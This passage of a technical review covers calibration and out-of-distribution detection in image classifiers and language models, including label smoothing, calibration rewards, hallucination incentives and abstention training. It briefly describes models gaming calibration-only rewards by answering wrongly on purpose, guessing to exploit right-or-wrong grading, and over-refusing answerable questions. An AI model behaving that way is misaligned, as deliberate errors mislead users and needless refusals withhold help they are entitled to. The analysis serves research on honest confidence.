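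The table gives AUROC. The relative Mahalanobis distance compares an input's features with those of the training images and needs no retraining.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confidence | 88.0% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 77.8% | 83.3% | 90.1% |
| Energy score | 87.6% | 91.2% | 80.9% | 79.8% | 82.5% | 90.9% |
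| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% | 92.2% | 80.2% | 82.9% | 82.6% | 88.1% |
| VOS | 87.7% | 90.8% | 80.9% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 91.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8% | 96.0% | 88.3% | 81.4% | 84.8% | 89.0% |

Outlier exposure was the best of these methods on all three sets of near images. On far images, it scored 5 points higher than ordinary confidence on CIFAR-10 and 4 points higher on CIFAR-100, but 1 point lower on ImageNet-200. LogitNorm did better than outlier exposure there on CIFAR-10 (96.7%) and ImageNet-200 (93.0%), and equally well on CIFAR-100 (81.5%).

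Zhang, Yang and colleagues conclude that outlier data help mainly when the test outliers resemble the training ones. The CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 results fit this, but the CIFAR-10 result fits less well, because training on photographs of objects clearly improved the network's average detection of digits, textures and scenes.

That average may not reflect failures on particular test sets. Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure improved their CIFAR-10 network's detection of most new classes, but not of MNIST's handwritten digits. They attribute the exception to how much digits differ from the natural photographs used as outliers.

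Another of their experiments suggests why. In the feature space of a Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet, they selected the 32 directions that best separated ImageNet from one set of novel images. Restricting a distance-based detector to these directions improved detection of that set but worsened detection of textures and of plants and animals. Features that help detect one kind of outlier may therefore be of little use for detecting another. In *GAFD-CC*, Zou, Xu and colleagues (2025) cite this dependence on representative outliers as a reason to prefer scores that need no retraining, though they do not test this dependence themselves.

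An extra class for outliers can fail in the same way. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. This is a deliberately hard case, since cups and skyscrapers cannot represent everything else in the world.

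### The objection to using a classifier as a detector

Li and colleagues object more broadly that a classifier's confidence reflects how sure it is about which known class to choose, while detection depends on whether the input belongs to any of them. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a network is rightly unsure which label to give even though the photographs are familiar. The AUROC for telling these photographs from images of new classes was only about 60%. ImageNet networks were also as confident about photographs of striped textures as about familiar images.

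Detectors that rely on a network's features can fail too. A network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks could do so without learning what separates cats from dogs. When the researchers tested it on dogs, a detector based on distances between features had an AUROC of 54%, barely better than guessing. They argue that better scores, larger models and more training data reduce such errors but do not fix the underlying problem. They think outlier exposure does not fix it either, because the network can still only choose among the known classes.

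This last claim is too strong, because outlier exposure does make confidence reflect whether an input is familiar, at least for inputs like those in training, as the earlier formula for the ideal output shows. The objection still applies to familiar but ambiguous inputs, such as photographs of two objects, which can get the same confidence as an outlier. A separate score, such as the one in DUL, could avoid this, but it might also fail on outliers unlike those in training.

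Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether a system should classify shifted inputs or flag them. For noisy images, or scans from another hospital, correct answers may be more useful than a warning. If so, outlier exposure at its usual strength would be a poor choice. The results for DUL suggest that a system can sometimes do both, but Zhang, Feng and colleagues were testing their own method.

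### A test on apple leaves

The experiments so far used general image collections. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* tested the methods on a specialised task, classifying 15,675 photographs of apple leaves as healthy or as showing one of four diseases. It used 18-layer ResNets pretrained on ImageNet, and its auxiliary outliers were 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, a set of pictures that ImageNet classifiers confidently get wrong.

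The table gives balanced accuracy (the average of the five per-class accuracies) and AUROC on three kinds of novel image. The "independent outputs" method gives each class a separate probability and uses no outliers.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 93.4% | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Independent outputs | 94.2% | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
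| Outlier exposure | 93.6% | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 92.3% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| WOODS | 91.6% | 77.7% | 87.4% | 76.2% |
| Extra class | 94.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

The standard network was usually more confident about flowers than about apple leaves. Outlier exposure doubled its AUROC on flowers without lowering accuracy, but independent outputs came within about 3 points of that result and needed no outliers. Energy fine-tuning detected flowers much better than outlier exposure did, but it lowered accuracy by about 1 point.

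The network with the extra class performed almost perfectly. The study treats its result as an approximate upper bound and leaves it out of the ranking because its training included labelled outliers. But outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning used the same 1,600 images and also treated them all as outliers. The better reason for caution is that the network with the extra class also had independent outputs and started again from the ImageNet weights, whereas outlier exposure fine-tuned the finished leaf classifier. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the advantage comes from the extra class itself.

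In this study, an extra class trained on miscellaneous pictures also caught cars and flowers, unlike in the experiment with keyboards and porcupines. Apple leaves are a narrow category, so almost any other picture may look more like the outliers than like apple leaves. Leaves of other crops would be a harder test. The study mentions other crops as possible inputs to a system in an orchard, but none of its three test sets is a collection of their leaves.

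## Language models, 2022 to 2026: smoothed targets and rewards for calibrated confidence

A language model is a classifier that predicts the next token, with every token in its vocabulary as a class, so researchers have tried some of the same remedies for overconfidence as in image networks. A language model can also write how sure it is, which gives it a second kind of confidence.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

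The first kind of confidence is the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. For a multiple-choice question, one rescales the probabilities of the options to sum to 1. For a longer answer, one can average the token probabilities, but this is less reliable because the model may split its probability among many phrasings of the same fact.

The second kind is stated confidence, a number such as "70%" that the model writes next to its answer. The number is generated text, so it may not match the token probabilities. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* that researchers still know little about whether such numbers reflect the model's real confidence.

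Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, often leaves token probabilities well calibrated. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain this by the loss that pretraining minimizes. If the texts to which a model gives a probability above some threshold had a higher total probability than their share of the training data, scaling their probabilities down by a common factor would lower the cross-entropy, so no such mismatch remains at a minimum of the loss. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

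Two later training stages can upset this balance. In instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example instructions and responses. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and a reward makes the better ones more likely. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence on stated confidence. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that after reinforcement learning from human feedback, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities. But Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that it was still too high, and Mei and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning could raise it further.

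### Smoothed targets in instruction tuning

*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* tested whether label smoothing prevents the damage from instruction tuning. The researchers fine-tuned three models with 2 to 8 billion weights on three instruction datasets, both without smoothing and with smoothing at α = 0.1. The table shows results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects.

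| Instructions | Model | Accuracy, one-hot | Accuracy, smoothed | ECE, one-hot | ECE, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Mistral-7B | 57.9% | 59.0% | 13.4% | 9.4% |
| Alpaca | LLaMA3-8B | 63.8% | 63.6% | 11.3% | 7.3% |
| Alpaca | Gemma2-2B | 52.8% | 53.2% | 34.3% | 12.5% |
| Tulu3 | Mistral-7B | 60.0% | 60.3% | 9.6% | 2.8% |
| Tulu3 | LLaMA3-8B | 65.1% | 64.6% | 5.0% | 1.2% |
| Tulu3 | Gemma2-2B | 53.3% | 53.1% | 34.1% | 2.0% |
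| OpenHermes | Mistral-7B | 60.2% | 60.2% | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| OpenHermes | LLaMA3-8B | 65.4% | 64.6% | 3.8% | 1.6% |
| OpenHermes | Gemma2-2B | 54.1% | 54.2% | 35.3% | 1.6% |

Smoothing lowered ECE in every row and on two other tests, HellaSwag (choosing the likely continuation of a text) and ARC-Easy (school science). Accuracy never changed by more than 1.1 points. The paper gives identical HellaSwag results for Mistral and Gemma after training on Alpaca, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

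These results include neither temperature scaling nor AUROC, so they don't show whether smoothing does better than a correction after training, or whether it makes errors harder to find, as it does in image networks.

Smoothing also increases the memory needed to train on a large vocabulary. Memory-saving programs for cross-entropy avoid storing the full table of logits, but they often do not support smoothing, which needs the sum of every token's logit. For 8,192 tokens and Gemma2's vocabulary of about 256,000, a standard program needed 28,000 MB to compute the smoothed loss and its gradients. A new memory-saving program that supports smoothing needs 1,164 MB, almost the same as without smoothing.

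### Large vocabularies and small models

When the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA3 models with 8, 3 and 1 billion weights on the same instructions, smoothing improved the calibration of the largest model but did much less for the other two. They argue that a small model with a large vocabulary cannot become very confident, so it has little overconfidence for smoothing to correct.

The last layer computes the logits from a vector of D activations, where D is the model's hidden size. If no activation is larger than σ_h, and the layer's weights stretch any vector by a factor of at most σ_C, the length of the logit vector is at most:

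R = σ_C σ_h √D

As with LogitNorm, a limit on the length of the logit vector also limits confidence. The paper gives the result as a lower bound on entropy. For a vocabulary of V tokens, the prediction that reaches this bound has a confidence of:

1 / [1 + (V − 1) exp(−R √(V/(V − 1)))]

With R = 14, the highest possible confidence is 97% for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 82% for one of 256,000. Doubling the hidden size multiplies R by √2, which raises the 82% to 99.9%.

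The formula gives only an upper limit on a model's confidence, and σ_C and σ_h also differ between models. Gemma2-2B fits this explanation poorly. It has a very large vocabulary and a hidden size of only 2,304, yet it was the most overconfident model in the table and gained the most from smoothing. The researchers attribute this to its soft-capping, which squashes large logits towards a fixed limit and, they claim, lets small models become overconfident. But squashing shortens the logit vector, which should lower the highest possible confidence, so the formula does not explain this result.

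### Languages absent from the tuning data

Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison on GlobalMMLU, a set of translated exam questions with four options each. The table shows averages over its 42 languages.

| Model | Instructions | Accuracy: before tuning, after, with smoothing | ECE: before tuning, after, with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | OpenHermes | 32.6%, 37.2%, 37.0% | 5.1%, 31.7%, 4.4% |
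| Gemma2-2B | Tulu3 | 32.6%, 35.9%, 36.0% | 5.1%, 18.5%, 4.3% |
| Mistral-7B | OpenHermes | 35.4%, 37.2%, 37.4% | 4.1%, 5.3%, 4.3% |
| Mistral-7B | Tulu3 | 35.4%, 39.1%, 39.4% | 4.1%, 6.6%, 4.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | OpenHermes | 43.1%, 43.9%, 43.8% | 2.3%, 7.1%, 3.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Tulu3 | 43.1%, 44.0%, 44.1% | 2.3%, 7.3%, 3.8% |

Instruction tuning raised confidence even in languages absent from the instruction data. In Yoruba, for example, confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same. Label smoothing removed most of the added miscalibration without any training examples in those languages.

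Smoothing helped less on MMLU-ProX, a harder test in 29 languages with up to ten options per question. It lowered ECE in all six cases, but by at most 2.2 points for the two larger models, whose ECE stayed between 11% and 15%. Ordinary tuning lowered Mistral's ECE on this test from 15% to about 13%, so instruction tuning does not always worsen calibration.

Label smoothing is less likely to cause underconfidence in a language model answering multiple-choice questions than in an image classifier. Huang and colleagues rescale the scores of the answer options to sum to 1. With 32,000 tokens and α = 0.1, smoothing multiplies each token's target probability by 0.9 and adds only 0.000003. If each option is a single token, rescaling cancels the factor of 0.9, so even a model that fits the smoothed targets perfectly would not be underconfident.

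### Facts the model already knows

Some training examples contribute more to overconfidence than others. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) divided science questions into those Llama3-8B could already answer and those it could not, then fine-tuned the model on six equal-sized sets that mixed the two in different proportions. ECE was lowest when the model could answer none of the questions beforehand, and it rose with the share it could answer. A share of one fifth was enough to worsen calibration.

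With only known facts, test accuracy stopped improving after about 200 training steps, but confidence kept rising. With new facts, accuracy and confidence rose together. New facts also gave a higher AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones after 600 steps, 85% compared with 77% for known facts.

Removing a quarter of the known questions from the training data improved calibration on one dataset but worsened it on another. And training on new facts can eventually make a model state more falsehoods, as Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024.

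Wang and colleagues instead keep all the examples but penalise confidence only on known ones. Their method, CogCalib, treats an example as known if the model's cross-entropy on it is below a threshold, which they update during training. It adds label smoothing, the entropy penalty or the margin penalty to the loss for those examples and uses plain cross-entropy for the rest. On multiple-choice tasks, it lowered Llama3-8B's average ECE by 65% compared with ordinary fine-tuning and by 56% compared with temperature scaling.

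CogCalib might still harm the ranking. Xia and colleagues traced the damage from label smoothing to the way it lowers confidence more on answers that are likely to be right, and CogCalib lowers confidence only on examples the model already knows. Wang and colleagues evaluated CogCalib by accuracy and ECE, which would not reveal this problem.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward pays for guessing

The usual reward for training a model to reason is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so training favours the guess however unlikely it is. If the model also states its confidence, that number has no effect on the reward, so a model that states 100% for every answer earns as much as an equally accurate one whose stated confidence matches its chance of being right.

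Damani and colleagues changed the reward by subtracting the squared error of the stated confidence, known as the Brier score. For a stated confidence q, the reward is:

- for a right answer: 1 − (1 − q)²
- for a wrong answer: −q²

If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the average reward simplifies to:

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q = p, so the expected reward for a given answer is highest when the stated confidence equals the chance of being right. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, a stated confidence of 0.3 gives an average reward of 0.09, while a stated confidence of 1.0 gives −0.4. When q = p, the expected reward is p², so the model also gets more reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With a 20% chance of being right, for example, the average reward is only 0.04.

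The reward for being right is essential because, with the squared error alone, a model can score better by giving wrong answers deliberately. An answer with a 30% chance of being right, stated with 30% confidence, earns −0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with zero confidence earns 0. Damani and colleagues warn that two earlier methods, by Xu and colleagues (2024) and Stangel and colleagues (2025), reward only calibration and could teach a model to do this.

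Some proper scoring rules cannot replace the squared error. The log score gives ln q for a right answer with stated confidence q and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, so its penalty has no limit. When it is added to a reward of 1 for a right answer, an answer with a 30% chance of being right and an honestly stated confidence earns −0.31 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so a model gets more reward for answering wrongly unless its best answer has at least about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded scoring rule avoids this problem if the reward for a right answer is large enough.

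### What the new reward achieved

Damani and colleagues used a method they called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) to train Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence score. They trained one version on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. They trained the other version on 15,000 mathematics problems.

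The table compares RLCR with the right-or-wrong reward. "Classifier" is a second 7-billion-parameter model that estimates whether the first model's answers are right. The unfamiliar tasks include trivia, common sense and graduate-level science.

| Trained on | Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Unfamiliar: accuracy | Unfamiliar: AUROC | Unfamiliar: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Untrained model | 39.7% | 54% | 53% | 53.3% | 54% | 40% |
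| HotpotQA | Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 50% | 37% | 53.9% | 50% | 46% |
| HotpotQA | Same, with classifier | 63.0% | 66% | 7% | 53.9% | 58% | 24% |
| HotpotQA | Same, token probability | 63.0% | 72% | 36% | 53.9% | 60% | 42% |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 69% | 3% | 56.2% | 68% | 21% |
| Mathematics | Untrained model | 56.1% | 56% | 39% | 47.8% | 53% | 45% |
| Mathematics | Right-or-wrong reward | 72.9% | 47% | 26% | 52.5% | 52% | 49% |
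| Mathematics | Same, with classifier | 72.9% | 78% | 10% | 52.5% | 55% | 33% |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 67% | 10% | 50.9% | 60% | 25% |
| Mathematics | RLCR after warm-up | 72.2% | 78% | 8% | 43.8% | 66% | 18% |

With the right-or-wrong reward, the HotpotQA model's accuracy and ECE add up to 100% and its AUROC is 50%, as one would expect if it gave nearly 100% confidence for every answer. RLCR cut ECE from 37% to 3% and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

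On unfamiliar tasks, models trained with RLCR were better calibrated than the alternatives, but without the warm-up their ECE was still 21% or more. They also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. RLCR training on HotpotQA raised accuracy on unfamiliar tasks by 2.3 points, while training on mathematics lowered it by 1.6 points.

The HotpotQA model's token probabilities were badly calibrated because the model had usually reached an answer in its reasoning, so it gave the tokens of that answer probabilities near 1 when writing it out. Yet these probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did. A correction fitted on held-out questions might have made them competitive with RLCR on HotpotQA, but the comparison doesn't include one.

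The warm-up fine-tuned the model on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. It gave the best calibration but lowered accuracy on unfamiliar tasks to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%. Damani and colleagues suspect the warm-up erased some of what the model had already learned.

Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA was 9%, and its responses were less than half as long. Asking the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 37% to 34%.

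*RL-ARC* (2026) also builds on the Brier score, but uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning as well as the confidence it gives with its answer. The method is meant to improve calibration without substantially reducing accuracy.

### Why confident falsehoods survive training

Kalai and colleagues apply the argument about guessing to the tests by which developers compare models. They first explain why pretrained models state falsehoods, or hallucinate, at all. A model that generates only valid statements could also be used to tell valid statements from errors, so generating is at least as hard as classifying. They prove that:

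rate of false statements ≥ 2 × classification error − (valid statements / possible errors) − δ

Here δ is the mismatch in total probability described earlier, which pretraining keeps small. No classifier can recognise the right birthday of someone absent from the training data, and there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. A pretrained model must therefore often get such birthdays wrong, even if its training data contain no errors. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had proved a special case. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

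Calibration in this theorem concerns the probabilities of whole texts, not the chance that an answer is right. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no false statements, and only its probabilities for whole texts are miscalibrated. A model can therefore avoid falsehoods after pretraining, as OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, points out.

Kalai and colleagues argue that falsehoods persist because most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit for admitting uncertainty, but possibly less than it gave for a fair answer that contained a falsehood. Developers use such scores to choose data, methods and models, so a model that guesses has an advantage over one that admits doubt.

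### Scoring with a stated threshold

Their remedy is to add a penalty for errors and state it in the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns on average:

p − (1 − p) t/(1 − t)

The expected score is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75, and 9 at t = 0.9. (The 2025 paper prints the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, which does not match its formula.) With t = 0.75, an answer that is 60% likely to be right scores −0.6 on average, so the model should decline to give it.

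An equivalent version gives 1 point for a right answer, t for declining and 0 for an error. If a model with confidence q answers whenever q is above t, its average score over all thresholds t from 0 to 1 is (1 + r)/2, where r is the reward used by Damani and colleagues. Therefore, testing a model at many thresholds gives it the same incentive as asking for its confidence and applying their reward.

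Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the idea on 4,326 short factual questions. As a safeguard, they had each of four models answer twice and decline if its two answers disagreed. The table shows the average score without and with the safeguard.

| Model | Accuracy only | Unstated penalty of 1 | Stated penalty of 1 |
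|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy. When the scoring penalized errors, the safeguard raised every model's score, whether or not the instructions mentioned the penalty. The penalty therefore corrects the incentive to guess even when models are not told about it. Stating the penalty also raised the scores of models without the safeguard, because they could adjust how often they declined to answer.

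The models did not adjust enough. Without the safeguard, all four had negative scores at stated penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by declining every question.

### Objections to threshold scoring

Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold. A model could learn to decline when it is told of a penalty in a test but still guess in ordinary use. A hidden penalty suited to each question would be closer to ordinary use, but someone would have to judge how much harm each error does.

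Grading answers only as right, wrong or declined is also crude. A small slip in a date counts the same as a dangerous error about an elevator's capacity, and there is no category for hedged answers such as "probably in autumn". A long biography with one false detail would count as wrong, just like an entirely invented one.

The evidence that grading helps falsehoods persist in language models is indirect. The experiment shows that accuracy scores penalise one safeguard. It does not show that developers reject safeguards for this reason, or that new scores would make models more truthful. The right-or-wrong reward in reinforcement learning directly encourages guessing, so changing the benchmarks without changing that reward might achieve little.

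## Language models, 2023 to 2026: training on questions the model cannot answer

The second remedy for image networks was to add training inputs on which the network should be unsure. For a language model, the counterpart is a question it cannot answer. Researchers train the model to respond to such questions by admitting uncertainty, for example with "I don't know". They call this abstention, which is different from refusing a harmful request. They do not use a uniform target, because a model that gave every token the same probability would write gibberish.

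### R-Tuning

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, argued that ordinary instruction tuning teaches models to guess. It trains a model to give the labelled answer whether or not the model learned that fact in pretraining, and it includes no examples of admitting ignorance. Their method has four steps:

1. Have the pretrained model answer every training question once.
2. Compare its answers with the labels, and sort the questions into those it got right and those it got wrong.
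3. Rewrite the targets. The main version keeps the correct answer to every question, then adds "I am sure" to the first group and "I am unsure" to the second. The replacement version swaps the answers in the second group for phrases such as "It is impossible to know".
4. Fine-tune the model on the new targets with ordinary cross-entropy.

The experiments used models with 3 to 13 billion weights, with questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions, and ParaRel, a set of short factual questions. The models were trained on some subjects and tested on both those and new ones. After training on ParaRel, the replacement version of LLaMA-7B answered 44% of questions on the training subjects, and 86% of those answers were right. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered every question and got 64% right.

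The tuned model mostly refused questions that LLaMA-7B could not answer correctly before any fine-tuning. The untuned model got 38% of all the questions right, but 72% of the questions that the tuned model later answered.

The main version of R-Tuning answers every question and gives a confidence score based partly on the probability of "sure". Zhang and colleagues measured how well this score ranked the answers by average precision, which is the share of right answers among those above a threshold, averaged over thresholds. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons, but by very different amounts. For LLaMA-13B on familiar MMLU subjects, average precision rose from 52% with ordinary fine-tuning to 69% with R-Tuning. For LLaMA-7B on familiar ParaRel subjects, it rose only from 93.3% to 93.6%, so a confidence threshold on the ordinary model would have worked almost as well.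 On new ParaRel subjects, it fell from 78% to 75%.

### Learning unfamiliar facts

Fine-tuning a model on correct answers to questions it cannot answer teaches it new facts. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied how this affects facts the model had already learned. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google language model, and questions about people, places and organisations.

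To find out what the model knew, the researchers asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, one set at a time. For each set, they took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, which gave 170 answers per question. They called a fact unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, as they were for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

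The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples from the training data made almost no difference. After 50 epochs, the model had memorised everything, and its accuracy was lower the more unknown facts the data contained. A linear formula fitted the results well (R² = 0.86):

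test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of data that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned)

If half of the examples are unknown, the formula predicts that learning all the unknown ones lowers accuracy by about 4.2 points. This matches the measured fall from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 epochs.

The test questions did not appear in the training data, so the model was losing access to facts it already had. After training only on unknown facts, it got 96% of the best-known facts right at the early stopping point but 56% after 50 epochs. Accuracy also fell, though less steeply, on types of question that were not in the training data.

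Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns to give answers that its knowledge does not support. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports evidence for another mechanism, in which newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

Stopping early or removing unknown facts avoids most of the damage. But training only on the best-known facts gave lower accuracy (40.5%) than training on facts the model got right only some of the time (43.6%). The experiment used a single model and short answers, so the figures may not apply to general instruction tuning.

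### Unfamiliar questions get the answers of unfamiliar examples

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed a more general explanation. When a model cannot work out the right answer to an unfamiliar training question, it can still lower its loss by learning what the answers to such questions look like. Its best option is a "blind guess", the single distribution over answers that minimises the total loss on all the unfamiliar examples. With cross-entropy, this is the average of their targets. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would also give this guess when asked unfamiliar questions after training.

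They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on MMLU with two sets of targets. In one, the correct options were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the other, the correct option for unfamiliar questions was always B or C, in equal numbers. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25% for each option, and the second model's approached 50% each for B and C.

Another experiment compared three versions of a model trained on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The first was trained on the correct answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. The second was trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it did so more often the less familiar a test question was. The third was trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions, and it abstained about as often on familiar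 questions as on unfamiliar ones. The "I don't know" labels therefore have to be on questions the model doesn't know the answer to.

Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern. Kang and colleagues rewarded right answers with 2 points and wrong ones with −3. When abstaining also earned −3, the models guessed on unfamiliar questions, and when it earned 0, they abstained. A random guess among four options earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. When abstaining earns 0, answering earns more on average only if the chance of being right is above 60%.

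A biography is harder to supervise, because the model may have learned some of the facts but not others. Kang and colleagues computed the reward for a biography by adding 2 points for each true claim and subtracting 3 for each false one. Checking every claim during training was too slow, so they trained a second model to predict the reward. This reward model can also be wrong about unfamiliar subjects. If it is trained on texts by a more knowledgeable model, its training data includes high rewards for claims it cannot verify, and it learns to give high rewards to unfamiliar claims in general.

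Their "conservative" reward model learned from texts that Llama 2 7B itself had written, in which unfamiliar claims were mostly false. The table shows the share of generated facts that were true.

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Standard reward model | Conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Film and book plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

Training with the conservative reward model produced responses with far fewer false facts than ordinary fine-tuning did, and at least as many true ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, the model with ordinary fine-tuning invented a small yellow dog and its owner, while the model trained with the conservative reward model called it a series of short films featuring puppets.

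### What refusals cost: 100 questions

The main drawback of this training is over-refusal, in which the model declines questions it could have answered. An experiment by Gekhman and colleagues shows the trade-off. Half of the facts in the training data were unknown to the model. When those facts kept their correct answers, the model got 43 of every 100 test questions right and 57 wrong. When "I don't know" replaced those answers, it got 36 right and 23 wrong, and declined the other 41.

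Accuracy on the answered questions rose from 43% to 62%, while the number of right answers fell by 7 and the number of wrong ones by 34. Declining 41 questions at random would have lost about 18 right answers, so the model learned something about which questions to decline. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and declining earns 0, the new model scores higher when that penalty exceeds 7/34, or about 0.2 points. Relabelling also protected the model from overtraining, since its accuracy on answered questions was still 62% after 50 epochs.

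The replacement version of R-Tuning does less well on the same calculation. The table gives percentages of all test questions, calculated from the published accuracies and answer rates. Refusal training is worthwhile when the penalty for a wrong answer is higher than the value in the last column.

| Questions | Model | Right: ordinary, with refusals | Wrong: ordinary, with refusals | Declined | Break-even cost |
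|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, familiar subjects | LLaMA-7B | 63.7%, 37.9% | 36.3%, 6.2% | 55.9% | 0.86 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | LLaMA-7B | 43.4%, 19.5% | 56.6%, 8.6% | 71.9% | 0.50 |
| MMLU, familiar subjects | LLaMA-7B | 33.3%, 4.4% | 66.8%, 5.1% | 90.4% | 0.47 |
| MMLU, familiar subjects | LLaMA-13B | 43.0%, 24.4% | 57.0%, 18.1% | 57.5% | 0.48 |
| MMLU, new subjects | LLaMA-13B | 51.2%, 32.5% | 48.8%, 15.8% | 51.7% | 0.57 |

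On familiar ParaRel subjects, the refusals removed almost as many right answers as wrong ones. On MMLU, LLaMA-7B declined to answer nine in ten questions and got fewer than 5% of all questions right. Reporting only the accuracy on answered questions hides these losses.

*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) gives two causes of over-refusal. First, questions that the model represents similarly can have opposite labels, because the model happened to get one right and the other wrong. Second, the model's knowledge changes during fine-tuning, so it may become able to answer a question whose training target is still "I don't know".

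The second cause fits the ParaRel results. LLaMA-7B got 38% of the questions on familiar subjects right before fine-tuning and 64% after ordinary fine-tuning, so training made many more facts accessible. R-Tuning sets its labels before fine-tuning. Its model answered 44% of the questions, which is closer to the 38% the model got right at the start than to the 64% it could have learned to get right.

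### Rewards for abstaining

Reinforcement learning can avoid fixed labels, because it scores the answers the model gives during training. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Its training algorithm samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If it samples one false answer and one "I don't know", a reward that treats both as failures gives each −1, so the model learns nothing from the pair. Under TruthRL's reward, abstaining scores 0.5 above the pair's average and the false answer 0.5 below it.

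The size of the reward for abstaining controls the balance between right answers and errors. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward could greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

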